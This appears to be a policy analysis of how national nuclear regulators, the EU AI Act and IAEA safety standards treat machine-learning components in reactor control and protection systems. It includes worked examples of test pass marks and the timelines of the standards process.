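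Reliability targets for nuclear safety systems are also at the top of the industrial scale. The highest grade in IEC 61508 for systems that act on demand covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100,000, which matches SSG-39's normal limit for a single system. A test method that works well for a factory machine allowed to fail once in 100 demands would need at least 100 times as many tests for a nuclear safety system.

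Real demands are also much rarer in nuclear plants. If 100,000 cars had the same emergency braking software and each needed it once a year, the fleet would produce 30,000 demands in less than four months. That is about the number needed to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. If 400 reactors each needed their protection system once every two years, they would take 150 years to produce as many. The reactors also differ too much to count as one population, and most of the demands would come from minor disturbances, not serious accidents.

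TR 5469 accepts simulated test data where real data lacks diversity, but calls for evidence that the simulator matches reality. A car maker can compare a simulated skid with a real one on a test track, while nuclear engineers often have to use scaled-down experiments and argue that the results apply to a full-size reactor. A safe fallback is also harder to provide for a reactor, because it needs cooling long after it shuts down, whereas a car can often just stop when its software fails.

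These objections are strongest at level A1, where a learned component would itself trigger the shutdown. They are much weaker for the water controller, which needs only a few hundred runs for each disturbance and has a conventional protection system behind it. SC 45A could reasonably borrow the classification, the data checks and most of the test methods, and set its own limits on failure rates and on the use of simulated evidence. Its explainability proposal excludes safety systems, so it would do neither for them.

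## What individual states require

No international standard yet sets requirements for a learned component in a safety function, so a supplier has to satisfy each national regulator under that country's own law. As of early December 2026, the United States, Britain, Sweden, Canada, South Korea, China, France and Japan all seem to lack a binding nuclear rule specific to learned components. Their general rules still apply, and some of their regulators have gone much further than others in deciding what evidence to ask for.

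### The American plan and its autonomy levels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates an AI tool only when someone uses it in an activity the agency already regulates. The *Status report on regulatory criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, notes that the American framework does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. But AI runs on a digital platform, so the existing requirements for instrumentation and control still apply.

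The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, prepares the agency's staff to review AI and imposes no duties on plant operators. When the plan came out, the NRC expected licence applications involving AI within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023). Two years later, the agency had received none. A similarly named document, Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, deals with the agency's internal use of AI.

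The 2023 plan sorts uses of AI by who makes the decision. The examples in this table are hypothetical:

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People, without AI | A technician reads a gauge |
| 1: Insight | People, with help from AI that does not affect safety or control | A search tool for old event reports |
| 2: Collaboration | People, who check and carry out the AI's recommendations | A network that suggests fault names to the control room |
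| 3: Operation | The AI, under human supervision | A learned water controller that an operator can override |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The AI, without human intervention | A remote reactor with no operators |

Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) reported that, under the draft plan, regulatory measures would vary with the level. But the NRC calls the levels "notional", and the plan does not attach a test or a failure rate to any of them. Levels 2 to 4 all cover decisions that could affect safety, but the scale does not separate minor effects from serious ones. A level 2 system that advises on accident response could need much stronger evidence than a level 3 controller that ordinary code keeps within safe limits.

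### Seventy-one guides with possible gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its existing rules could cope with AI. The Southwest Research Institute did the analysis, and the NRC published the report in October 2024. Nuclear Engineering International describes the method. The analysts started with the NRC's regulatory guides, which are often more detailed than the regulations, and asked three questions about each:

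- Can anyone use AI within the guide's scope?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
- Does the guide help a reviewer evaluate it?

They then looked for conflicts in the regulations themselves. Of more than 500 guides, 71 had potential gaps, or about one in seven. The analysts sorted these into eight categories:

- **Manual actions:** the guide implies that a person performs a task.
- **Special computations:** the guide does not help a reviewer judge a calculation made with AI.
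- **Tests before operation:** the list of systems to test may omit AI.
- **Control room habitability:** the guide protects people, who may be absent from an autonomous plant.
- **Periodic testing and monitoring:** the guide implies that people do this work. This category contains the most guides.
- **Safety-related software:** the guide is adequate for AI but may need a supplement.
- **Radiation safety:** the guide reserves tasks for certified professionals.
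- **Training and human factors:** the operator's role may change.

Most of the regulations are flexible because they require an action without specifying that a human must perform it. They also leave the method of calculation open, except that models of the emergency core cooling system and of fracture toughness (the resistance of steel to a spreading crack) must be based on physics.

The number 71 is little indication of how hard the gaps are to close, since a guide that mentions a technician needs only a small edit. The verdict on safety software looks generous, because a guide can allow a neural network and still give the reviewer no way to judge parameters that nobody can trace to a requirement.

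The institute suggested new guides on cross-cutting issues rather than changes to all 71 existing ones. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to proceed, as Dennis (2025) reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. It preferred various kinds of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to one universal guide on AI. The less desirable options included revising the guides one by one, relying on consensus standards, making a new regulation and doing nothing. The group recommended choosing the form of guidance that suits each subject area, starting with areas such as online monitoring, where a use of AI has already been identified.

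As of early December 2026, the NRC does not seem to have issued an AI guide for applicants. The achievements it listed in late October include a steering committee and a public workshop. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

### What reviewers asked in an American mock application

The best indication of what the NRC might ask for is an exercise with two national laboratories. *What would review of an AI application look like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how Argonne prepared a mock submission and Sandia worked out how to evaluate it. The AI application monitored equipment that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant for some advanced reactors. The equipment includes a cold trap, which cools the sodium so that impurities crystallise out.

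The software contains a physics model whose settings come from training data. If the measurements move away from the model's predictions, it treats the difference as a symptom and calculates which fault is most likely. For a single fault F and symptom S, the calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(F given S) = P(S given F) × P(F) / [P(S given F) × P(F) + P(S given no F) × P(no F)]

Suppose a blocked trap produces the symptom 90 per cent of the time and a healthy trap 5 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of traps are blocked at any moment, a trap with the symptom has a 15 per cent chance of being blocked. If only 0.1 per cent are blocked, the chance is less than 2 per cent. An alarm set at 10 per cent would sound only in the first case, although the sensor readings are identical.

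This is why the reviewers asked how the developer sets the prior probabilities, P(F), and the alarm threshold. They also asked how it split the data between training and testing, how accuracy varies with each input, what happens when a sensor fails, and how the operator will decide that the model needs recalibration. These questions are worth asking about almost any learned component.

An application would go through a readiness check before the detailed review. Reviewers would rate it from 1 to 4 in each of five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For performance, level 2 means a test on a broad benchmark, level 3 a test on the specific task, and level 4 a test with the end user plus a strong account of the uncertainty.

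The exercise did not set a required accuracy, which is the number an applicant most needs. Vilim and colleagues leave for future work the principle that this number should depend on the AI's effect on plant safety. They also chose a fairly easy case, a physics model, which an engineer can inspect in ways that are not possible with a deep network. They expected to publish a full report in early 2026, but in March the NRC was still presenting a draft.

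### Britain: weighing the risk against the benefit

British nuclear law requires a licensee to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The licensee must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and the remaining risk must be tolerable. Under such goal-setting rules, the licensee must justify how it meets the goal. In a policy paper, ONR (2024) aligned its approach to AI with five principles that the government wants regulators to interpret for their own sectors: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions.

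ONR then commissioned a study of what makes an AI system easier or harder to justify, which Adelard completed in March 2026. The study, an engineering analysis and not an experiment, compares AI development with the conventional life cycle and maps what shapes an AI system's behaviour, including training data, operators, monitors and connected equipment. It distinguishes four levels of autonomy: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. Adelard recommends that Britain develop its assurance methods on the first three levels before attempting full autonomy.

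The study's main conclusion is that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. One reason is that developers use AI where they cannot specify the right answer, because otherwise they could write an ordinary program. This is true of most uses, but not of a small network that approximates a slow simulation, because the simulation supplies the right answer.

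Since the component itself is hard to trust, Adelard expects a licensee to make one or more of these claims about the whole system:

- The plant stays safe whatever the AI does.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people will prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but it prevents more serious ones.

A designer can limit the AI component's outputs to a range in which every value is safe, to support the claim that the plant stays safe whatever the AI does. Adelard points out that the plant would also stay safe with a random number generator in the AI's place. The licensee must therefore also show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

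If the licensee relies on other equipment to prevent the hazard, monitors can check whether the AI's inputs are within the expected range, whether its internal state looks abnormal, and whether its outputs break a fixed limit. A simple monitor usually cannot check whether an output is correct, because a monitor that could do so could replace the AI. Adelard also advises against relying on an AI model's confidence score, because there is little evidence that the score matches the chance that the output is correct.

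The claim that the AI prevents more serious hazards fits British law particularly well. Suppose that undetected leaks cause a serious event at a plant 10 times in 100,000 years on average. A learned leak detector would prevent half of these events, but its false alarms would distract operators and cause 2 new ones. The total would fall from 10 to 7, so the detector would improve safety even though it sometimes caused harm. But if it actually caused 6 new events, the total would rise to 11. The licensee therefore still needs a credible upper limit on the harm the AI can do, and the ALARP argument does not avoid the problem of measuring reliability.

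Adelard says that after a change to the data, the algorithm or even the order of the training examples, the developer will probably have to validate the whole model again. This conflicts with the need to retrain models to correct for drift. Repeating the hypothetical water controller's 17 days of simulator runs every three months would occupy a simulator for 68 days a year. Adelard accepts that some learned systems may be practical only where the plant rarely changes.

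These conclusions are advice to ONR, not requirements. In its companion route map, Adelard judges that Britain is early in a first research phase of one to two years. The first AI systems for low-integrity uses would follow within about five years, and more critical ones within three to ten. Adelard says AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical applications, but it does not recommend a general ban. It keeps a category for tightly constrained systems whose benefits justify the risk.

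### Sweden: a review after the first approval

*Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025) reviews the literature for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority and draws on a 2023 online conference. It finds many proposed uses in safety analysis, operation and maintenance, but little guidance on which method suits which task or what data it needs. It recommends that the industry and other stakeholders work towards standard guidelines and safety requirements.

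The authority decided that it did not need to take specific further action in the short term. It would follow developments and spread knowledge of AI among its staff, including those who oversee and license plants. It also conceded that its steps so far had been small and needed strengthening.

Six months before the review came out, Sweden's general rule on vessel inspections was enough to cover machine learning at the Ringhals nuclear plant, because it defined the demonstration that any system must pass. Sweden has no equally clear test for a learned component that controls a reactor.

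### China: plans from industry and research institutes

China's published plans for AI in reactors come from designers and researchers. For example, the China Nuclear Power Engineering Company produced the intelligent-plant framework annexed to the IAEA's 2025 report.

A more ambitious plan followed on 17 July 2026, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a road map for building AI into the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). This new kind of reactor system would breed fuel, transmute used fuel and generate power. A test facility called CiADS is under construction. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI road map unveiled to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (2026) describes nuclear energy as a field with "zero tolerance for safety failures".

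An accelerator-driven reactor is subcritical, which means that its chain reaction dies out unless a particle beam keeps supplying neutrons. If each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next, one neutron from the beam leads to a total of:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is about 33 at k = 0.97 and 50 at k = 0.98, so a control error that raised k by only 0.01 would increase the power by half. But conventional equipment could stop the chain reaction by switching off the beam, whatever a learned controller was doing. This is an advantage for assurance, although the fuel would still need cooling afterwards.

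The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) lists five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of the physical system, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The project's leaders want to combine data with physics models and expert knowledge to make the AI less opaque. That is sensible, but the announcement gives no acceptance criteria and does not specify whether "continuous evolution" means occasional retraining with new checks or learning during operation. Adelard and ENIQ would treat those two very differently.

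China's nuclear regulator does not seem to have published a rule on AI in plants. It uses AI in its own work, and IAEA experts praised this use after a review mission in July 2025 (Hou, 2025, *China's use of digital, AI tools praised by intl body*). That praise does not indicate what the regulator would accept in a reactor. However, China's Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center belongs to the regulators' task force on safety-critical software, whose common positions also apply to machine learning.

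### Canada, South Korea, France and Japan

Canada's regulator commissioned research because people in government, industry and universities worried that companies were interested in using AI before the regulator was able to set requirements for it. *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications* gives the example of predictive maintenance, which could save companies a great deal of money. The regulator did not yet know enough about AI to judge it. Canada later helped write joint principles, but these also set no requirements.

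Canadian and South Korean organisations also belong to the software task force, so a supplier in either country can start from the task force's common positions. France and Japan have no members in it. French work with the NRC and Japanese support for the Nuclear Energy Agency's trial exercises do not show what either country's regulator would require of a machine-learning component in a plant.

### Does the EU AI Act reach nuclear plants?

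The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) applies across industries and has no exemption for civil nuclear plants. Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the management and operation of services such as the electricity supply. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act therefore probably covers a machine-learning component that helps to shut down a power reactor in Sweden or France.

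Other cases are less clear. According to recital 55, the safety components of critical infrastructure protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function. A leak detector fits this description. A learned water controller may not, even though its failure could be dangerous, because the reactor cannot run without a water supply. A plant that makes nuclear fuel does not supply electricity, so the Annex III entry probably does not cover it. Nuclear safety also comes under the separate Euratom Treaty, and the EU's other treaties may not derogate from it. A supplier could argue that Euratom law takes priority wherever the two conflict.

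The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. For critical infrastructure, the provider can assess its own compliance, whereas a nuclear regulator would examine the safety case. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning in use. The Act is therefore more permissive on retraining than nuclear practice, but complying with it would not exempt a plant from stricter nuclear rules.

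Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so planning around the original date alone is risky.

### The positions side by side

| | Legal status | AI in the highest safety class | Evidence | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | General rules; apparently no AI guide for applicants | No AI-specific ban; safety-system rules apply | Case by case; Vilim and colleagues asked about data, accuracy and thresholds | No AI-specific rule; reviewers asked how the operator would decide |
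| Britain | General legal goals; commissioned research is advice | No ban; Adelard doubts that all uses are feasible | Safety case showing that risk is tolerable and ALARP | No AI-specific rule; Adelard expects full revalidation |
| Sweden | General rules | No AI-specific ban apparent | Qualification for vessel inspections; no AI-specific test for control | No AI-specific rule apparent |
| Canada | General rules; non-binding joint principles | No AI-specific ban apparent | Joint principles and task force positions | No AI-specific rule apparent |
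| China and South Korea | General rules | No AI-specific ban apparent | Task force positions on software | No AI-specific rule apparent |
| France and Japan | General rules | No AI-specific ban apparent | No AI-specific criteria apparent | No AI-specific rule apparent |
| EU AI Act | Binding law; reach into nuclear plants probable but unsettled | No ban; high-risk duties apply | Risk management, data quality, records, oversight, accuracy | New assessment after a substantial change that was not planned |

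### One learned model, two verdicts

Two legal systems can disagree about, for example, a learned model that predicts how hot the fuel becomes after a pipe break. Suppose the fuel must stay below 1,200 °C and a trusted physics program takes hours to calculate each case. The learned model takes seconds, and a proof shows that its prediction is never more than 20 °C below the program's answer. For one accident it predicts 1,150 °C, so the program's answer can be at most 1,170 °C.

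A British licensee could submit this proof and argue that the learned model is good enough. In the United States, a reviewer would have grounds to reject the learned model as the official analysis, however small its error, because the rules require models of emergency core cooling to be based on physics. The American supplier could still use it to search thousands of cases quickly, then run the physics program on the worst ones.

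Goal-setting regulation can also be stricter than prescriptive regulation. Suppose a prescriptive rule accepts any leak detector that misses no more than 10 per cent of leaks. A machine-learning detector misses 8 per cent, while a conventional one misses 3 per cent and costs about the same. Both satisfy the rule, but a British inspector could reject the machine-learning detector because the conventional one is a reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further.

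Neither country fits its label perfectly. Most American regulations don't prescribe a method, and Britain's ONR expects licensees to follow established standards or justify departing from them.

### No rule is not a ban

The American physics requirement restricts AI by excluding purely data-driven methods from certain calculations. By contrast, a guide that tells a technician to read a gauge every week was probably written without AI in mind, and an American regulatory guide describes one acceptable method without ruling out others. Counting the 71 guides with gaps as prohibitions would therefore be wrong.

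Even where no rule bans AI, a network in a protection system must meet the general requirements for specification, testing and independence, and a regulator can reject it for failing them without mentioning AI. The first applicant must also help work out what evidence would be enough, and the regulator may not agree. Dennis recommends early meetings and shared drafts, and points to the NRC's earlier evaluations of machine learning as a source of requirements for modern uses. The extra work may be modest for a vibration monitor on an ordinary pump. For a network that shuts down the reactor, it could cost more than the network is worth, and the plant's operator would then choose conventional equipment.

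## How the IAEA standards could be changed

Where national rules do not cover learned components, each applicant has to work out with its regulator what evidence is enough. A change to the IAEA standards could affect many regulators at once because, as Johnson and Duchac explain, most countries based their regulations on the requirements of either the IAEA or the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA could revise its design requirements, finish a new guide on innovative technology, or add paragraphs to its existing guides, all of which take years. Regulators could also apply a clause on unproven designs that is already in force.

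### Who approves a standard

A new or revised standard begins with a document preparation profile, in which IAEA staff explain why member states need the text, what it will cover and when they expect to finish each stage. The steps below come from the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) for the full revision (working number DS562) of SSR-2/1, the design requirements for nuclear power plants.

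| Steps | Work | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Staff write the profile | The IAEA's internal Coordination Committee |
| 3–4 | Committees examine the profile | The review committees, then the Commission on Safety Standards |
| 5–6 | Experts and staff write the draft | The Coordination Committee |
| 7 | Committees decide whether all member states should see the draft | The review committees |
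| 8–9 | Member states comment and staff respond | No separate approval |
| 10–11 | Staff submit the revised draft | The Coordination Committee, then the review committees |
| 12 | Editors prepare the final text | The Commission on Safety Standards and the Publications Committee |
| 13 | The IAEA formally establishes the standard | The Board of Governors, for Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements only |
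| 14 | The IAEA publishes the standard | No separate approval |

Six committees, covering nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport, emergency preparedness and nuclear security, will review DS562. A Safety Guide does not need the Board's approval, so new text in SSG-39, the guide on instrumentation and control, needs one fewer approval than new text in SSR-2/1. *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)* (2025), a list kept by the German expert organisation GRS, shows one proposed guide on safety assessment as withdrawn at Step 3 and another, on small and floating plants, as on hold.

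### Why SSG-39 took seven years

Work on SSG-39 began in 2009, and the draft had already been through one large round of comments when the Nuclear Safety Standards Committee rejected it in November 2012. According to Johnson and Duchac, the committee's members disagreed about how to determine the reliability of digital systems, how to assess common cause failures in safety systems, and what criteria to set for diverse backup systems. The compromise, reached at an extra meeting in February 2013, was to move all three subjects into an annex that gives information but no recommendations.

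Member states then had eight months to comment. They sent 386 comments, and the IAEA accepted 159. Comments on failures of automatic control systems started a new argument among three influential committee members. The committee endorsed the guide in June 2014, and the Commission on Safety Standards followed in November. The IAEA then held the guide back for a year and a half while it revised its higher-tier requirements after the Fukushima accident.

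Given this history, quick agreement on learned components seems unlikely. The committee could not agree on reliability, shared faults and backups even for conventional software, and a trained network makes these questions harder.

The table compares what happened to SSG-39 with the IAEA's plans for DS562 and for DS537, the draft guide on innovative technology. The DS537 dates come from the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022).

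| Stage | SSG-39, actual | DS537, planned in 2022 | DS562, planned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the draft | From 2009 | Q4 2023 | Q3 2026 |
| Committees release the draft for comment | 2013 | June 2024 | Q4 2028 |
| Staff address member states' comments | 2014 | Q2–Q3 2025 | Q1 2030 |
| Committees approve the revised draft | June 2014 | November 2025 | Q2 2030 |
| Publication | May 2016 | Q2 2026 | Q2 2031 |

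DS537 has fallen behind its plan. GRS's status page *DS537* still listed the guide at Step 8, the comment stage, in December 2025, a year after that stage should have ended. The IAEA does not seem to have published the guide by early December 2026. DS562 was at Step 4 in April 2026, according to GRS's *DS562*, and no draft of the new requirements seems to be public yet. The IAEA estimates that DS562 will need about 400 weeks of expert work, compared with 30 for DS537.

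### AI is missing from the plan for the design requirements

The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) for DS562, the revision of SSR-2/1, does not mention AI in its August version. Neither do the objective, scope and planned structure in the November version. SSR-2/1 mainly addresses water-cooled plants on land, and the IAEA wants the revision to also cover reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, as well as small and transportable ones. Apart from cybersecurity, the scope does not cover software.

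The drafters will review every requirement, so they could still add something on learned components, but their method makes this unlikely. They will check whether each requirement applies to all reactor technologies and leave it unchanged if it does, without considering whether it suits software trained on data. Requirement 63, on computer-based equipment, should pass this check easily, because computers can control both molten salt and water-cooled reactors.

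Committee members can object when they see the draft in late 2028, but member states in general must wait for the formal comment period in early 2029. Even a successful objection would not help the designers of China's planned accelerator-driven system, because the IAEA has excluded that kind of reactor from the revision.

### Applying the clause on unproven designs

Paragraph 4.16 of SSR-2/1 already covers unproven features and departures from established engineering practice. The IAEA's draft guide, *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, reproduces it in full. The designer must demonstrate safety through research, performance tests with "specific acceptance criteria", or experience from other relevant applications. The feature must then be tested as far as practicable before use and monitored in service. These are "shall" statements, which rank one tier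 above anything in a Safety Guide.

The hypothetical fault-diagnosis network from the discussion of SSG-39 is a good test of the clause. It takes one minute of sensor readings and outputs one of 20 fault names. The numbers below are illustrative.

The operating organization first has to decide whether the clause applies. If the crew treats the diagnosis on the screen as a hint and still works from symptoms, practice has not changed much. If they use the diagnosis to choose an emergency procedure, the organization has departed from established practice and needs to demonstrate that this is safe.

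Research comes next, and it might show that a small leak and a faulty level sensor produce the same readings for the first three minutes. No amount of training would then let the network tell them apart after one minute, so the designers would let it answer "leak or sensor fault". They would also add the answer "unknown" for anything that resembles none of the 20 faults. The researchers should also compare the simulator with recordings of real disturbances, because the network learned only from simulator runs.

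The performance tests need a pass mark, which is harder to set than it looks. Suppose the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence, for each fault, that the network gives the wrong name less than once in 20 cases. The shortest test is 59 correct answers out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For all 20 faults, that makes 1,180 correct answers in a row. Now take a network that is wrong only once in 100 cases, which is five times better than the regulator demands. Its chance of passing is:

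0.99¹¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.000007

The test would reject nearly every good network. A longer test that tolerates a few errors works much better. With 260 runs for each fault and up to seven errors allowed per fault, a network that is wrong once in 20 cases still has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing for that fault. A network that is wrong once in 100 cases now has about a 90 per cent chance of passing for all 20 faults. This test requires 5,200 independent runs, which would take 36 days on one simulator at ten minutes per run. The developer and the regulator have to agree on the number of runs and the pass mark beforehand, because anyone who has already seen the results can choose a pass mark to fit them.

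The word "or" in the clause seems to let a designer offer experience from elsewhere in place of tests. That can be reasonable for a valve with ten years of service in a refinery at similar temperatures and pressures. A diagnosis network in a refinery, however, has been trained on different readings and faults. Its record may show that operators can work with such a tool, but not that the nuclear version recognises a leaking steam generator tube. Experience with the same version at a plant of the same design would be far better, but a regulator should ask for tests in either case.

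The plant has to test the network as far as practicable before it enters service. The tests would not include deliberately breaking a steam generator tube, but the plant can run the network on live readings, hide its output from the crew, and count the false alarms. Three months without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 12 a year, so the plant may want a longer trial. Crews should also practise on a simulator with a network that is sometimes wrong.

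The clause then calls for monitoring in service to verify that "the behaviour of the plant is as expected". This works for a new type of pump, because a failing pump changes how the plant behaves. But a diagnosis network could become less accurate for years while the plant ran normally, because no fault occurred to expose the problem. Staff therefore have to monitor the network as well as the plant. Repeating the original 5,200 runs would not help, because a frozen network always gives the same answers to the same inputs. Staff should instead check whether live readings still resemble the training data, and run new tests whenever they update the simulator to match a change in the plant.

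Paragraph 4.16 does not cover retraining. On a cautious reading, a retrained network is a new unproven feature and needs another 36 days of tests.

Regulators can use this clause now, and it puts the work in a sensible order. But every number in the example was a choice, so one regulator could accept one wrong name in 20 cases while another allowed only one in 100, and both would be following SSR-2/1.

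### The draft guide on innovative technology now covers operating plants

In 2022 the IAEA planned to exclude operational safety, alternative ways of operating a plant, and new systems for existing reactor designs from DS537. That would have left out most current uses of AI, which help staff maintain and monitor operating plants. GRS's page on DS537 still lists these outdated exclusions.

The draft that the IAEA sent to member states applies to everything from "currently operating water cooled NPPs" to small modular reactors. Its definition of innovative technology includes modifications to operating reactors, new modes of operation, and new ways to inspect and maintain equipment. The draft no longer lists operational safety as an exclusion. The title has also changed, from "power reactor designs" to "nuclear power plants".

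The draft guide still leaves out innovations that have no safety implications. It would not cover a search tool for office documents, and probably not a vibration monitor on an ordinary pump, but it would cover the same monitor on an emergency pump. It also does not cover fuel factories and other nuclear facilities, although the IAEA says they might adapt its recommendations.

Six paragraphs of the draft deal with instrumentation and control. They recommend a systematic search for new failure modes, including software failures, and special attention where a plant relies on two different digital systems for diversity. This is relevant to a learned component with a conventional digital backup. The draft also warns that automation might mislead operators or disable functions they need.

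Another four paragraphs deal with AI. They acknowledge that the industry has little experience with it and make three recommendations. The plant should provide evidence that failures and limitations of AI do not affect the fundamental safety functions. It should demonstrate that AI will not lower the overall level of safety, taking account of the uncertainties. Where operators rely on AI or receive input from it for safety actions, the plant should show that the AI does not stop them from acting in time.

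The draft's recommendation on safety functions implicitly allows a learned component to trigger reactor shutdown only if other equipment provides an adequate backup. Without that backup, a failure of the component would affect a fundamental safety function. This requirement is close to the British sandbox's rule of assuming that the AI has failed.

It can also conflict with the recommendation on overall safety. The hypothetical leak detector in the discussion of British law improved overall safety, even though its false alarms caused some serious events. But if those events involved a loss of cooling, a failure of the AI affected a fundamental safety function, and the draft does not explain which recommendation should take priority.

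Another paragraph in the draft is easier to apply. It states that advice given to operators by innovative technology should be consistent with the plant's procedures in all relevant conditions. If the diagnosis network recommended a procedure for each of its 20 faults, and the plant had eight operating states, engineers could check all 160 combinations by hand. This would prevent the network from recommending the wrong procedure for a fault it had identified correctly, although the diagnosis itself could still be wrong.

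The AI paragraphs list the effect of data on a model's development and performance as a challenge but do not recommend how to deal with it. They also do not mention retraining or drift, or set acceptance criteria. The IAEA is much more specific about passive safety features, such as cooling systems in which water circulates because warm water rises. For passive features with small driving forces, it recommends scale tests, computer models that developers validate against those tests, comparison with the real plant during start-up, and periodic tests to detect degradation.

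Like these cooling systems, learned components may work only in a narrow range of conditions, and small changes in their surroundings can upset them. The IAEA could follow the same pattern for AI, with tests on unseen data in place of scale tests, a trial on live readings in place of the start-up comparison, and regular checks for drift in place of the periodic tests. Adding this would take perhaps half a page.

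It is unclear whether anyone proposed such a change. Four committees reviewed the draft before it went to member states, according to the IAEA's *Explanatory Note*. States then collected comments in their own ways. ARPANSA's *DS537 Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants* records that Australia, which has no nuclear power plants, held an online consultation that has since closed. The IAEA can still change the text in response to comments, but the committees may be reluctant to accept much material that member states have not seen.

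### Amending the guides on control systems and human factors

The most direct solution is to amend SSG-39 and SSG-51, the guide on human factors engineering. The IAEA plans to consider AI when it next revises them. It scheduled a review of SSG-39 for 2026, according to its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) for a guide on computer security. But GRS's list of August 2025 shows no revision of either guide, and no profile for such a revision seems to be public as of early December 2026. SSG-51 is fairly recent. GRS's *DS492* shows that the IAEA first published it in 2019.

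These are the places in SSG-39 that would most need new text:

| Subject | Existing paragraphs | What new text could recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 9.11 on software requirements; 9.14 and 9.93 on traceability; 7.158–7.164 on tools | Specify what the data must contain for each fault and plant state; keep the final test data away from the developers; link each version of the component to its data |
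| Operating limits | 2.96 on outputs in each plant state; 9.11(j) on what software must not do | State the conditions in which the plant may rely on the component, and what conventional equipment does outside them |
| Retraining | 2.131 on keeping validated and installed software identical; 2.157–2.167 on changes | Freeze the component; repeat all tests after retraining unless the developer can justify fewer |
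| Monitoring | 2.165 on trial periods for replacements, plus a new paragraph on drift | Check inputs and results regularly; set the point at which the plant stops relying on the component |

The revision of paragraph 9.11 needs the most careful wording. The paragraph recommends complete software requirements, which nobody can write for the diagnosis network. New text could instead accept a required success rate for diagnosing each fault, but only where a complete specification is impossible. Otherwise a supplier could use the exception to avoid specifying a network that approximates a known formula.

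The new text in SSG-51 would cover the people who use the component. The topics the IAEA listed for its 2025 meeting in Daejeon included responsibility for safety when people work with AI, the failure of an AI tool that supports operators, and the effect of AI on staffing. An amendment could recommend, for example, that a plant should not reduce its control room crew because of an AI tool until it has shown that the smaller crew can cope when the tool fails. The meeting's topics for SSG-39 included verification, data quality and the independence of safety equipment from AI, but not retraining or drift, which are at least as important.

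The IAEA could change both guides without rewriting them completely. It has a procedure called revision by amendment, which it used in 2023 to update eight guides on research reactors as a single package. All six committees still reviewed that package, but amendment would let them discuss a few pages on learned components without reopening the 2012 arguments about digital systems in general.

If the committees approved a profile in early 2027 and the work took just under four years, as the IAEA originally planned for DS537, the amended guides would appear around the end of 2030. If it took seven years, as SSG-39 did, they would appear in 2034. The IAEA once held SSG-39 back to wait for revised requirements, and it could do so again because the new SSR-2/1 is due in 2031.

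The computer security guide may be published first, since the IAEA plans to release it in the first half of 2029. Its profile lists AI among the technologies the guide will examine. The current version has overlaps or inconsistencies with other IAEA guidance, partly because it was written in parallel with SSG-39. Learned components could cause a similar problem. If the plant discovered that an attacker had tampered with the diagnosis network's training data, the security staff would want a corrected network immediately, while the safety staff would want to test it for 36 days. The plant could switch the network off in the meantime, but only if the crew had kept up their skills without it. Both guides should give the same advice on this situation.

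### Agreeing early or waiting for experience

When the IAEA announced the Daejeon meeting, it linked slow agreement on digital guidelines to the reliance on proven technology and said the guidelines urgently need to be revised for AI.

The history of SSG-39 only partly supports this explanation. By 2012 the industry had decades of experience with computers in nuclear plants, but the committee members still disagreed about how to judge the computers' reliability. More experience might not have settled the matter. The last year and a half of delay was unrelated to whether the technology was proven.

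There is a serious case for waiting, though. Johnson and Duchac write that a fundamental assumption behind SSG-39 is that industry is already highly proficient at developing control systems and mainly needs to learn what is special about nuclear ones. Nobody can yet assume the same proficiency with learned components whose failure would have serious consequences. The IAEA reasoned similarly in its 2022 profile for DS537. It judged that there was too little information and experience to recommend how to design specific innovative technologies, and chose to write about general approaches.

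A bad recommendation would also be hard to remove. The two guides that SSG-39 replaced were about 14 and 16 years old when it was published. At that pace, regulators might still be consulting detailed advice from 2021 in the late 2030s.

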